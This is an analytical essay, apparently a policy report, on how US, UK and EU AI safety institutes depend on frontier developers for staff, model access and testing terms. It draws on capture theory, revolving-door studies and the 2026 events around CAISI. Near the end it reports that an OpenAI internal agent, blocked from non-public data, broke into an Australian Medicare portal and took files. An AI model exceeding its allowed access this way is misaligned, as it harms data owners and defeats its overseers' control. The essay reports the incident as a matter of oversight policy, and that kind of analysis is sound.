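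The industry also wants the institutes to have more public money. The trade association techUK had asked for the increase in UK AISI's budget, and OpenAI has called for more support for CAISI. Companies may want the institutes to be competent because their findings help companies fix their models and reassure customers. They may also expect well-funded voluntary testing to make compulsory rules look unnecessary. Either motive would lead them to ask for more funding, so their requests are weak evidence of whether the institutes are too friendly to them.

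### How the institutes found their people

Vice President Kamala Harris announced the US institute in November 2023. It had no director until February 2024, and Reich, who joined that April, thinks he was about the fifth person there. FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* lists the people who joined the institute's leadership with him. Two came from posts elsewhere in the administration, and Reich and one other came from universities. Only Christiano had worked for a frontier developer, and he had since founded a nonprofit research centre. But his job, designing and running the tests, was the one that most required knowledge of frontier models.

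The institute was short of money from the start. Axios' *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024) reported that NIST was asking Congress for $65 million to carry out its share of President Biden's executive order on AI. Reich says Congress never funded the institute in his time, but FedScoop's figures imply funding of $10 million a year from fiscal 2024. Both may be right if the money came out of NIST's general budget.

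By the summer of 2024, the institute had 20 to 25 people trying to develop the science of testing, test the companies' models, and spread their methods at home and abroad. That November, they helped launch a ten-member international network of safety institutes. So the United States was relying on about two dozen people, some of them on loan, for its technical judgement and much of its technical diplomacy.

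Reich recalls that at a staff retreat that summer, a colleague thanked everyone for passing up the much higher salaries they could have earned in industry. Reich objected that they were working on the century's most consequential technology inside the legitimate institutions of a democracy, and asked whether they would rather have gone to some bad start-up.

When the Trump administration took office in January 2025, it suggested that agencies consider dismissing employees who were still on probation, which according to Hyperdimensional included nearly everyone at the institute. The mass dismissal never happened, but a government that hires a whole team at once can lose all of them while they are still on probation, and few people would be available to replace them.

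UK AISI had more money and recruited more widely. The New York Times reports that its staff came from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The head of its red team, Xander Davies, is a 25-year-old American who joined after Harvard instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Recruits like him weaken the claim that only the companies can supply the people governments need, since an institute with enough money can train some of its own.

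Davies still needs the companies' models to practise on, and access is harder to replace than staff. In April 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws across the world's networks. It gave only one government body outside the United States, UK AISI, access for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. Britain could not have compelled Anthropic, an American company, to give it access. Anthropic probably chose UK AISI partly because its testers were good enough to be useful, which suggests a government with skilled staff gets more access. Other governments had to rely on what Anthropic and the British chose to publish.

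### A model in which influence buys information

*Regulatory capture and quality* (Tai, 2016) uses a formal model to explain why a government might accept some influence from industry. In the model, a political leader (the "principal") leaves a policy to an official (the "agent"). The official is captured when the industry's costly efforts shift her preferences toward its own. Some of these efforts, such as lavish hospitality, only win her over. Others also produce information that makes the policy's effects less uncertain.

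An industry that expects no influence in return has less reason to produce useful information. Tai therefore finds that a leader generally does better with an official whom the industry can influence by producing such information than with one who shares the leader's views and is immune to capture. The official must, however, start out more opposed to the industry than the leader is.

An example with invented numbers, much simpler than Tai's mathematics, illustrates this. A ministry must decide how long to delay a model's release. The danger warrants either 20 or 60 days, with equal probability, and nobody in government knows which. The developer wants the shortest average delay. It can find out the right number through research that is as burdensome for it as eight days of delay. If it does the research and shares the result, working with the developer wins over the ministry's official,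 and she sets a delay ten days shorter than she otherwise would.

| The official | Delay she sets without research | Delay she sets with research | Does the developer do it? | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the ministry's aims, immune to influence | 40 days | 20 or 60 days | No | 20 days |
| Shares the ministry's aims, open to influence | 40 days | 10 or 50 days | Yes | 10 days |
| Starts ten days stricter, open to influence | 50 days | 20 or 60 days | Yes | None |

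The developer gives the immune official no research because it would lose eight days by doing so, and the research would be as likely to lengthen the delay as to shorten it. With either of the other officials, the research shortens the average delay by ten days, which is more than the eight days the developer loses. The official who started out stricter than the ministry ends up making the choice the ministry would have made if it had known the facts.

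The result depends on how far she moves and what kind of influence works. If working with the developer shortened her delays by 30 days instead of ten, the strict official would end up 20 days too lenient, and the ministry would be no better off than with the immune official. If hospitality would win her over just as well at a cost of five days, and doing both would gain the developer nothing extra, the developer would choose hospitality, skip the research and still shorten her delays by ten days. The ministry's average error would then return to 20 days.

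### Whether the assumptions hold for AI

Tai illustrates the model with two sets of rules from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. Frontier AI differs from the model's assumptions in several ways.

The model matters only if companies won't produce information without the prospect of influence. Developers already test their models for their own purposes, and Reich thought they were glad to let the government test them too. If so, a government could get much of this information without giving up anything. The model fits better where sharing could harm or embarrass the company, as with unreleased models or research that might justify a longer delay.

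This view also assumes that the companies' information improves policy. *A theory of soft capture* (Agrell and Gautier, 2010) models a political leader who asks a regulator to report on a company, when only the company knows what type of company it is. If accurate checking is expensive, a regulator with little money is tempted to pass on the company's own account. An institute with 30 people is closer to this situation than one with 100, so the case for accepting company influence is weaker where the government has spent less on its own testers.

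Leaders also need to be able to pick officials who start out sceptical. The pay gap may help by accident. Someone who gives up a large salary to test models for the government is perhaps more likely than her former colleagues to worry about what those models can do. But someone else may accept the same pay cut because they expect to return to industry with better contacts. Leaders also choose officials for reasons other than scepticism. In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new head, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days, and Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic.

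Scepticism towards companies is also harder to define when they disagree, because an official who is strict with one may be doing what another wants. A government would need to know which company's influence it was trying to offset.

The most important difference is that Tai's official makes the policy, whereas a safety institute only advises on a national position. Companies can also go directly to the president or prime minister. In another paper, *A Reverse Rationale for Reliance on Regulators*, Tai suggests that agencies may be useful partly because they stand between outsiders and the leader. An official's policy preferences may let her obtain better information from an outsider than the leader could. In the earlier example, a developer needs good evidence to persuade an official who will otherwise impose 60 days, but much less to persuade a leader who already wants 20. This protection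 works only if the leader listens to the agency before the company's chief executive.

### Former insiders as critics

Someone who has worked at a developer knows what its reports leave out. Suppose a company reports that its model completed 24% of a set of hacking exercises. A career official may ask whether the figure is correct, while a former employee would ask how many attempts the model had at each exercise, whether it could use the same tools as a real attacker, whether the company tested the final version, and which exercises it dropped from the set. She would also know who at the company could answer. The tester in the earlier case, who defended her old employer's threshold, might also have been the only person in the room who knew that the company had considered a lower one.

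*Democracy and Industry Capture of the Executive*, published by Georgetown's law school, observes that experts with industry ties often understand from the inside what a proposed regulation would do. A negotiator could ask such a person how much staff and time a company would need to comply with a rule it calls "impossible."

Some insiders become public critics. In 2026, a little-known Anthropic engineer resigned and warned about the dangers of AI development. The Associated Press reports that Trump made a series of policy changes afterwards, though the timing does not prove that the resignation caused them. The warning carried weight partly because it came from someone who had worked at a frontier developer, and a government that excluded everyone with that background would also exclude critics like this one.

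A former employee who knows the right questions may still not ask them. According to the Georgetown article, the officials around her may be unable to tell whether private interests have influenced her advice, because they lack her inside knowledge. Relying on one former employee surrounded by generalists is therefore riskier than having several from rival companies work alongside people trained elsewhere, because they can catch one another's assumptions.

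All of this justifies hiring from the companies, but only within limits. In Tai's model, the government gains only if the company cannot win the official over more cheaply by other means, so the bargain depends partly on closing off gifts, shares and promised jobs. The government loses little knowledge by setting these limits, because a tester who has sold her shares in her old employer understands its models as well as she did before.

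Other limits do have drawbacks. If an institute barred a former AI company employee from working on her old employer's models, it would lose her help on the models she knew best. UK AISI could perhaps give the work to someone else, but an institute of about 30 people might have nobody else who could do it.

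## The view that political leaders set the positions, not technical staff

Some people think presidents and prime ministers have their own reasons for what they propose and refuse, such as growth, rivalry with China or the next election, and use technical advice mostly to fill in the details. They doubt that what technical staff believe ends up in a country's position, as critics and defenders of expertise dependence both assume. If this view is right, it matters little whether a safety institute's testers used to work for OpenAI, and a company that wanted to influence a treaty would do better to talk to the president.

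### When biased advice can change a decision

A leader's own views can determine a country's position whoever advises him. Suppose a president believes that binding limits on AI would let China overtake his country, and would accept them only if he thought there was at least a 40% chance of a catastrophe without them. Independent experts at his safety institute would put the chance at 15%, and former company employees would put it at 10%. He would refuse the limits either way, so the former employees' bias would not affect his decision.

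A president with no strong view might accept limits at 12%, so the choice of staff would decide his position. Hiring therefore matters most when a leader is undecided or close to changing his mind, and hardly at all when neither set of experts would change his answer.

But somebody may have persuaded the first president that limits would help China. The senators in Leach's study heard much the same argument from an Nvidia executive. An executive who can talk to the president may be able to raise the 40% figure to 60%, which would benefit him far more than a five-point change in the institute's estimate. So a leader can make every decision himself and still decide as the companies would like.

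### CAISI in 2026

CAISI's recent history is the best evidence that a government can make large decisions about AI without giving its technical staff much say.

In April 2026, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher who had led CAISI for four days, reportedly because he had worked at Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Department of Energy's Office of Science in Trump's first term and had earlier worked at the Office of Naval Research, according to NDTV.

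At about the same time, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) reports that this became public only in October, when the news site The Information quoted a senior Commerce official.

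In May, CAISI announced testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Later that month, the Commerce Department removed without explanation the part of its website that described them. The tests seem to have continued, since two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer in July that its staff were still testing models as before.

In June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, which probably reduced the centre's influence more than losing a director did. Congress, journalists and other governments can ask why the president ignored a published finding, but the official who receives an unpublished one can decide how much effect it has. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

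In July, the White House launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the reporting of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. The White House named the Commerce Department as a participant but not CAISI, although finding such vulnerabilities is part of CAISI's work. Fall's resignation after about three months was confirmed on 20 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). The administration did not say why he resigned. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, took over as acting director.

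On 12 October, The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official told the site that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown the move was needed. On 8 November, the Associated Press described informal reporting to the White House, which may be part of the same arrangement. CAISI still had no permanent director at that point.

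In late November, Trump dismissed Cairncross and made Jay Clayton acting national cyber director until the Senate confirms a permanent director, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump names Jay Clayton acting national cyber director*. If the CAISI officials still answer to whoever holds that post, they now answer partly to Clayton, who also runs the intelligence agencies and chairs the Super Intelligence Force.

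According to the Associated Press story, carried by ABC News, critics of the move toward the White House fear that officials could change or bury CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both could happen. Staff who report to the White House may be heard more often, but they would find it harder to contradict the president in public.

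The decision to stop publication of the findings is some evidence against the view that technical staff don't matter, because a government has little reason to withhold findings that nobody would act on. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy group, offers another explanation. He thinks the administration increasingly treats model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. Secrecy would keep the findings from the public but not necessarily from the president.

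### Who decided on Mythos and Fable

In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable 5, citing national security. Lutnick lifted them nearly three weeks later and said that Anthropic had dealt with the government's concerns.

This decision concerned a particular model's dangers, so technical evidence should have counted for a lot. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline. But Transformer concludes that the tests had little effect and that the outcome came from a "war of influence" among people with access to the president, including several business leaders.

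| Person | Post at the time | Reported part |
|---|---|---|
| Howard Lutnick | Commerce Secretary | Headed the department that formally imposed and lifted the controls, but seems to have had less influence than others |
| Scott Bessent | Treasury Secretary | Pressed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access |
| Susie Wiles | White House chief of staff | Pressed for the same thing |
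| Ryan Baasch | Deputy director, National Economic Council | Pushed for demands that were easier on industry |
| David Sacks | Former White House AI adviser | Competed for influence, with views close to Baasch's |
| Chris Fall | Head of CAISI | Received a briefing on the model's abilities and held technical meetings with Anthropic |

According to Transformer, Politico named seven officials who discussed the government's first response: Bessent, Lutnick, Cairncross, the Commerce official in charge of export controls and three White House aides. None of them worked at CAISI, and Fall's meetings with Anthropic took place the following Monday. CAISI also had a marginal role when the administration delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

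This account depends on what people involved in a political fight chose to tell reporters, and it may understate CAISI's role. Lutnick gave a technical reason for lifting the controls, so somebody must have judged whether Anthropic had fixed the problem, and CAISI was the obvious office to ask. Its staff may have helped settle what Anthropic had to change, even if others had already decided that the models should return. Since Bessent and Wiles wanted access restored anyway, the episode does not show whether they would have listened if CAISI had advised keeping the models off the market.

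Export controls resemble a negotiating position more than most domestic AI policy does, because they determine what foreigners may use. The people who settled this question would probably also have a say in whether the United States accepts international limits on releasing such models.

### The companies' own access to the president

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. According to Stan (2026), in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*, the accord is one page long and has no penalties or timetable, and Microsoft and Amazon attended but declined to sign.

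The administration has not said how it will check whether the companies keep their promises. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what government testing is for if the largest companies set up their own evaluators or hire outside ones. Trump can cite the accord when people ask about safety, and it didn't require any findings from CAISI first. It also requires little of the companies, which makes it hard to tell whether they persuaded Trump to leave them alone or agreed with a president who already wanted to.

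Access has not protected the companies from investigation. Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, attended the signing while his agency was investigating two of the signatories, OpenAI and Anthropic. He is also one of the four leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, which Stan notes has no budget or legal authority of its own.

Investors have kept their access too. Sacks and Krishnan stepped down as Trump's AI advisers earlier in 2026, but Sacks now sits on the president's technology advisory council. The Force's reported charter also lists him as an external participant, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The Force has 120 days to report to Trump on subjects including standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. Its agenda goes beyond what companies want, since the charter also proposes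 considering whether the law should require them to report security breaches to the government.

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had the closest access. He was not on the original passenger list for Trump's trip to Beijing in May 2026. According to NDTV Profit's *Was It Really the Affair?*, Trump phoned him, and on 12 May Huang flew to Alaska to board Air Force One while it refuelled. In September he attended the state dinner in Washington for China's president, Xi Jinping.

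Being on the plane does not prove that he influenced what Trump said to Xi. The evidence of his influence on chip exports is stronger. Observer's *Jensen Huang's Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) credits Huang with helping to reverse the administration's 2025 ban on selling chips to China. In CBS News' *Inside Lutnick's Commerce Department*, a former Commerce official recalls that staff learned from The New York Times that Nvidia could sell its H20 and H200 chips to China. The official thought it "pretty clear" that Trump and Huang had made the decision between them.

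That official spoke anonymously and was inferring what happened in a conversation between two other people. Trump may also have wanted the sales for reasons of his own. Even so, the story fits the view that leaders decide, because the department responsible for export controls apparently had no part in a major change to them. Nvidia doesn't lend governments testers or unreleased models. Huang's influence came from his company's importance and his relationship with Trump, so no rule about hiring at CAISI would have affected it.

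Trump also kept Huang close against the advice of some of his own officials. Before Huang boarded the plane, Secretary of State Marco Rubio briefed Trump on intelligence that Huang was involved with a woman suspected of working for Beijing. China denies that she was a spy, and the attorney general later said investigators had reached no conclusion. A former official told The Washington Post that some of Trump's national security team wanted to end Huang's influence over the president.

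They did not succeed for long. Nvidia announced Huang's resignation on 12 November. WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* reports that the board reinstated him on 23 November after pressure from Trump and Vice President JD Vance. Trump said the board had done "what we wanted them to do". So influence between a company and a leader can run both ways, and a chief executive who owes his job to the president is in a weaker position to oppose him.

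The export controls also show that staff can still affect whether a country's position is carried out. Bessent complained in November that the Commerce Department had not followed through on enforcement, although Trump had made clear that China should not get Nvidia's chips above a certain level. Former officials told CBS News that up to 50 skilled staff had left the department in 18 months. It had also gone more than a year without adding a company to the Entity List, the register of firms that need special licences to buy American technology. But the former officials said the experts had wanted to act, and blamed two political appointees, Lutnick and his deputy, Jeffrey Kessler, for blocking enforcement.

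### Two readings of Burns's removal

Burns's removal after four days in office seems to refute the fear that people from frontier developers will quietly steer governments. The White House treated his time at Anthropic as a reason to remove him, and an official whom the president can remove that easily is in no position to shift national policy in his old employer's favor.

But his background seems to have counted against him because the company was Anthropic. Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, was still CAISI's head of AI safety in July. A government worried about capture would have asked both men the same questions about shares, contacts and job offers. The administration was hostile to Anthropic, so the removal looks more like a test of political loyalty than of independence.

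It may also have increased the companies' influence. After Burns left, CAISI had a director for about three months and then an acting one who also had to run NIST. A weak office is easy to leave out of meetings, and the people who do attend hear about AI from chief executives and investors. Tai thought agencies could offer protection through sceptical officials, but Huang did not have to get past one first.

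It is hard to say how much difference Burns would have made. Fall had no known ties to a frontier developer, and leaders largely ignored him too. Burns might have been a better-informed director in June, when the question was whether Anthropic's models were safe to release. But officials who distrusted Anthropic would hardly have trusted a former Anthropic researcher to answer it. A director can give up his shares and judge his old employer fairly, but he is of little use if leaders assume he is biased.

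The two readings are compatible. A president can dismiss the former employees of a company he dislikes and take calls from the chief executive of one he likes. National positions would then follow the preferences of whichever companies he favoured, and those companies might change as his friendships did. This influence doesn't come from the government's dependence on companies' expertise, though an independent institute that leaders listened to might help them resist it.

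### Whether the same holds in the United Kingdom

British leaders also make the final decisions, and UK AISI has no more power than CAISI to give orders. But its staff are much closer to the people who decide. Transformer judges that UK AISI has more influence across government than CAISI because it feeds its findings into regulation and works with other bodies such as the National Cyber Security Centre. Jade Leung was the prime minister's adviser on AI while she was UK AISI's chief technology officer. In September 2025, a former chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became UK AISI's interim director.

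The British prime minister moved the country's institute into the Cabinet Office in July 2026, so Britain and the United States have both brought their testers closer to the top of government. CAISI had lost its director, its right to publish and its place in important decisions before the White House took closer control of its staff. The British institute, by contrast, had much more money and had been publishing its findings, including those on Mythos.

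The claim that technical staff don't matter is therefore weaker in Britain, so their backgrounds matter more there. The government promoted Leung, who had come from OpenAI. If people from the companies keep the companies' assumptions, those assumptions can reach the prime minister more easily than the president, because the prime minister listens to his institute and the president ignores his.

None of this shows that a British minister has ever changed a negotiating position because of the institute's findings. Britain also faced less of a conflict because most frontier developers are American. Fewer chief executives in Britain have billions of pounds at stake in a prime minister's decisions, so the institute competes with fewer people for his attention. It might have less influence if one of those companies were British and he wanted to protect it.

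## Do officials who come from the companies keep the companies' views?

The British prime minister listens to his safety institute, and some of its senior people used to work for frontier developers. How worrying this is depends on how an official's career affects her judgement. She might favour a company she used to work for, out of loyalty or because she still trusts its methods, or one she hopes to join. She might also have learned a way of thinking about AI from her former colleagues, which could influence her even if she favoured no particular company.

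These three hypotheses predict different behaviour from, for example, a tester who has left company A for a safety institute and wants to work next at company B.

| If officials favour | She would go easy on | When it would show most | Colleagues who came from universities would |
|---|---|---|---|
| a past employer | A | Soon after she left A | Show nothing similar |
| a hoped-for employer | B, and any other company that might hire her | When companies are hiring | Do the same if they want the same jobs |
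| a worldview learned among colleagues | A, B and their rivals alike | At all times | Gradually come to agree with her |

A minister who suspects that his adviser is too lenient toward company A can get a second opinion, but it will match the first if all his advisers learned the same view of AI. A shared worldview is also the hardest of the three to detect, because an official who is equally lenient toward every company will look fair when his treatment of them is compared.

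### People who have moved between companies and governments

Paul Christiano has moved from OpenAI to government and back. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, he led the company's alignment research from 2017 to 2021. He joined the US institute in April 2024 and stayed after the administration changed. In September 2026, the foundation appointed him to its board and to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety across OpenAI. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* (2026) says the committee has the final word on releasing new models.

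Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) reported that he was joining the boards of both OpenAI and its nonprofit. The foundation's announcement specifies that he has a full seat on its board but is only a non-voting observer on the company's board.

According to the announcement, he also remains a senior technical adviser at CAISI, where he will recuse himself from everything related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations, not just those of OpenAI's models. This removes the obvious conflict of interest, but it also means that CAISI can no longer use one of its most experienced testers for testing. The recusal does not cover general advice, such as which risks the government should study, where a worldview would matter more than loyalty to a company.

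Jade Leung went from OpenAI to UK AISI and has since risen to be its vice-chair.

Dean Ball, the main author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, moved from government to an AI company. He was a senior policy adviser at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, then a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. *OpenAI hires Trump's AI architect and Google's Shazeer* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI hired him in June 2026 to lead a new policy team. *OpenAI Brings In Ex-Trump AI Advisor Dean Ball As AI Policy Battle* (Outlook Business, 2026) gives his starting date as 6 July and says the team's subjects include relations between frontier developers and governments.

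These careers show that people move in both directions, but not why they moved or whether a job changed their advice. Former employees can also be critics. According to Jordan News, Christiano has warned that rapid development could lead to an irreversible loss of human control, and that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. The Anthropic engineer who resigned in 2026 gave a similar warning from outside government.

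A former employee may think her old company is moving recklessly fast and still share much of its outlook, such as the beliefs that the main danger is a catastrophe caused by a very capable model and that testing is the best way to find out whether a model poses that danger. An official from a labour ministry might instead start with jobs, and one from a poorer country might start with who gets access to the technology.

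Former employees did not necessarily learn their outlook at a company, either. In his talk, Reich said that the small AI safety organisations around Berkeley tend to have some connection to Open Philanthropy, a large funder, and to the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good. He was describing research groups, not the institutes' staff. But if companies and institutes both recruit from this community, their employees may agree because they had the same friends and teachers before any of them worked for a developer. They would then support the companies on some questions and oppose them on others.

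Individual careers cannot show how common such moves are. Counts of each institute's staff by former employer, and of where people went when they left, would be more useful.

### Officials who hope for a job in industry

Most of the good measurements are of officials leaving government, and the results conflict. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, found the clearest evidence of leniency toward prospective employers. They matched more than a million decisions by American patent examiners to the examiners' later jobs. Many examiners leave to join law firms that file applications for inventors, so they often rule on applications from firms that might hire them. After two years at the patent office, examiners typically earn between $75,000 and $104,000, while law firms pay new practitioners between about $100,000 and $160,000. The office assigns applications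 more or less at random within each specialist group, so examiners can't pick easy cases from firms they like.

Patent examiners granted 12.6% to 17.6% more patents to firms that later hired them. That means granting about 75 to 80 of every 100 applications instead of the usual 67 or so. The lower estimate compares how the same examiner treated different firms, so the result is not only due to generous examiners finding jobs more easily. The additional patents also seem to have been worse, since patents that examiners granted to their future employers received 21% to 27% fewer citations in later patents.

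An examiner might approve a firm's applications and want to work there simply because they admire it. Tabakovic and Wollmann checked for this in several ways.

- The leniency was greater in years when firms were hiring many examiners. Admiration should not rise and fall with the job market.
- Examiners also granted 6.2% to 11% more patents to other firms in the same postal district as the one that hired them. These were firms they might well have joined.
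- Examiners who later left were more generous to firms near their old universities, which is where they tended to find jobs. Examiners who stayed at the office were not.

The last check is the most persuasive to me as a piece of design, but that is beside the point here.

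## Can governments check what the companies tell them?

An official's old loyalties matter less if her colleagues can check what she tells them. If a former employee of a developer assures a minister that the company's new model is safe, a government that has tested the model can compare her advice with its own results. Otherwise, it has to rely on her or the company. Testing provides this check only if the company does not control what the testers see.

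### Who controls a government test

For the United States, Britain and the EU, the table shows who decides whether a test happens, which version of the model the testers get, how long they have, which safeguards stay on, what they may publish and which foreign governments may see the results.

| Decision | CAISI | UK AISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a test happens | Developer agrees voluntarily | Developer agrees voluntarily | Commission can insist, on grounds in the AI Act |
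| Which version | Developer supplies it | Developer supplies it | Commission can demand access to a model on the EU market |
| How long | By agreement, with up to 30 days for a new cyber review | By agreement | Commission sets a deadline for access |
| Which safeguards stay on | Developers often reduce or remove them | By agreement | Commission can ask for deeper access, including source code |
| What the public sees | White House has stopped reports | No rule in the published memoranda | Commission, within confidentiality rules |
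| Who sees results abroad | By agreement with developers and allies | By agreement with developers and allies | Commission, within confidentiality rules |

The version an institute tests matters because a developer may keep adjusting a model until shortly before release. If the institute gets a version on 1 May and the company trains it further until 20 May, the institute will have tested a model that the public will never use. The testers may be unable to tell how much has changed.

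Testing time matters most for rare behaviour. Suppose a model escapes its restrictions in 2% of attempts. An institute that manages 50 attempts in ten days has a 36% chance of seeing no escapes. With 30 days and 150 attempts, that chance would fall to about 5%. So a developer that granted ten days instead of 30 could make a clean result much more likely without hiding anything.

Testers need a model's safeguards off for some tests and on for others. If the model runs only on the company's computers, the company has to switch them off. Testers can partly check this by sending requests that the public version refuses, but they may not notice if another restriction remains.

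### The current terms

CAISI said in its May 2026 announcement that its agreements also cover assessment after release and testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other agencies can take part, and a group of officials from across government gives CAISI feedback. CAISI had renegotiated its older partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's directives, so the government has some say over the terms. But one aim of the agreements is "driving voluntary product improvements", so the company decides whether to fix any fault CAISI finds.

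An executive order of 2 June 2026 added another route for checking cyber risks. According to Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models*, the order directs officials to develop a classified set of tests and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers can voluntarily submit such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to partners they choose jointly with the government. The order rules out compulsory licensing. The National Security Agency, which collects foreign intelligence and protects government networks, administers the tests, according to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026).

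This could fix the problem in the invented case of the hacking exercises, where an institute checked a company's result but accepted the company's threshold. Under the order, the government writes the questions and sets the threshold. But outsiders cannot check whether the threshold is sensible, because the tests are secret. NTD's *Trump Signs AI 'Cyber Defense' Executive Order* (2026) reports that the government's access also comes with confidentiality and nondisclosure requirements. CAISI still leads the unclassified evaluations, so the United States now has two testing programmes, and the more secret one handles the risk that worries other governments most.

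Britain relies on memoranda that the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which used to oversee UK AISI, signed with three developers. The memoranda are voluntary and not legally binding.

- DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) continues an existing research collaboration with UK AISI on the capabilities and risks of AI. It also proposes using Anthropic's data on how people use its models to inform the government's view of the economy.
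- DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is vaguer. The work with UK AISI "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information.
- DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025) goes furthest. Google DeepMind promises UK AISI "priority technical access" to its frontier models, and the memorandum lasts 36 months, which takes it to about December 2028.

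None of the memoranda includes a minimum testing period, a right to a model with its safeguards removed or a right to publish. "Priority" could mean access before the public, before other governments or before other researchers. The memoranda cover much more than testing. The Google DeepMind one includes a possible "Gemini for Government" offer and a version of the company's model based on England's national curriculum. It states that taking part will not help or harm the company in competitions for public contracts. But the same department was seeking both the company's help with public services and access to its models, and it might hesitate to press too hard for one in case it lost the other.

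The relationships seem closer than the memoranda require. Isaac and Larter (2025) write in *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* that Google DeepMind has tested its most capable models with UK AISI since November 2023. The company planned to share proprietary models and data and to publish joint reports. The institute learns things from this work that it could not learn from outside. But a company that co-writes a report has a say in its wording, so a joint report is weaker evidence of independence than one the institute writes alone.

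The EU has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026, when the Commission became able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Its AI Office can demand documents from a developer. If the documents do not settle whether the company is complying, or if officials want to investigate a serious EU-wide risk, the office can evaluate the model itself or appoint outside experts to do it. A company that refuses access or supplies misleading information can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

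British and American testers cannot impose a comparable penalty on a developer that misleads them. But the EU's powers mainly concern models that companies offer in Europe, so a company can limit what the EU can examine by delaying a European launch. The powers are also new, and the office needs staff who can tell when a developer's documents leave something out. The right to demand a model makes a government less dependent on companies for access, but not for staff.

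### What independent tests add

OpenAI's report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. This is the clearest evidence that outside testing catches faults the companies have not already found and fixed. According to Transformer, neither report lists any vulnerabilities found by CAISI.

That does not show that CAISI found nothing. Some of its findings may be classified, and it may concentrate on measuring what a model can do, which would not produce a list of faults. The companies also choose which findings to publish. Two documents are a small sample, and they are better evidence of what the public can see of each institute's work than of the work itself.

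A company that summarizes an institute's findings in its own report can describe a fault as minor or fixed, and readers cannot tell how many others it left out. When UK AISI published its own findings on Mythos, readers could compare them with Anthropic's account. They cannot do this when an institute shares its findings only with the company.

In June, the White House told CAISI to stop publishing, so American testers mostly lost that option. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* explains that CAISI could share findings with the public and other researchers because it is a civilian agency, and that analysts doubted this would continue if security agencies gained more control. OpenAI had told officials that it was important to preserve CAISI's power. A company might reasonably prefer a familiar civilian tester to security officials who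 could delay its model releases.

The halt did not cover everything. In July CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. NIST (2026) reported that the model might resist attempts to hijack it or talk it out of its safeguards better than comparable Chinese models, but warned that anyone running it on their own computers could get around those safeguards.

CAISI did not need Z.ai's permission to test GLM-5.2 because it is an open-weight model, meaning its developer has published the trained model for anyone to download. Testers can choose the version, take as long as they like and remove the safeguards themselves. The obstacle to checking closed models is therefore often the company's control over access, not a lack of testing skill. As a result, an American negotiator can give a foreign delegation a public government report on a Chinese model but may have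 nothing comparable on the latest American ones.

### The Australian portal

A government can test a model to learn what it might do, but may depend even more heavily on the developer to learn what the model has already done, as Australia found in 2026.

In June, OpenAI asked an internal agent, an AI system that carries out tasks on its own, to research medical spending. The agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of public models, failed to get non-public data from one Australian agency. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government gave to parliament.

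| Date (Australian time) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips | 83 |
| 11 September | Agency staff notice the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness, tells the signals intelligence agency and takes the portal offline | 88 |
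| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear about it | 92 |

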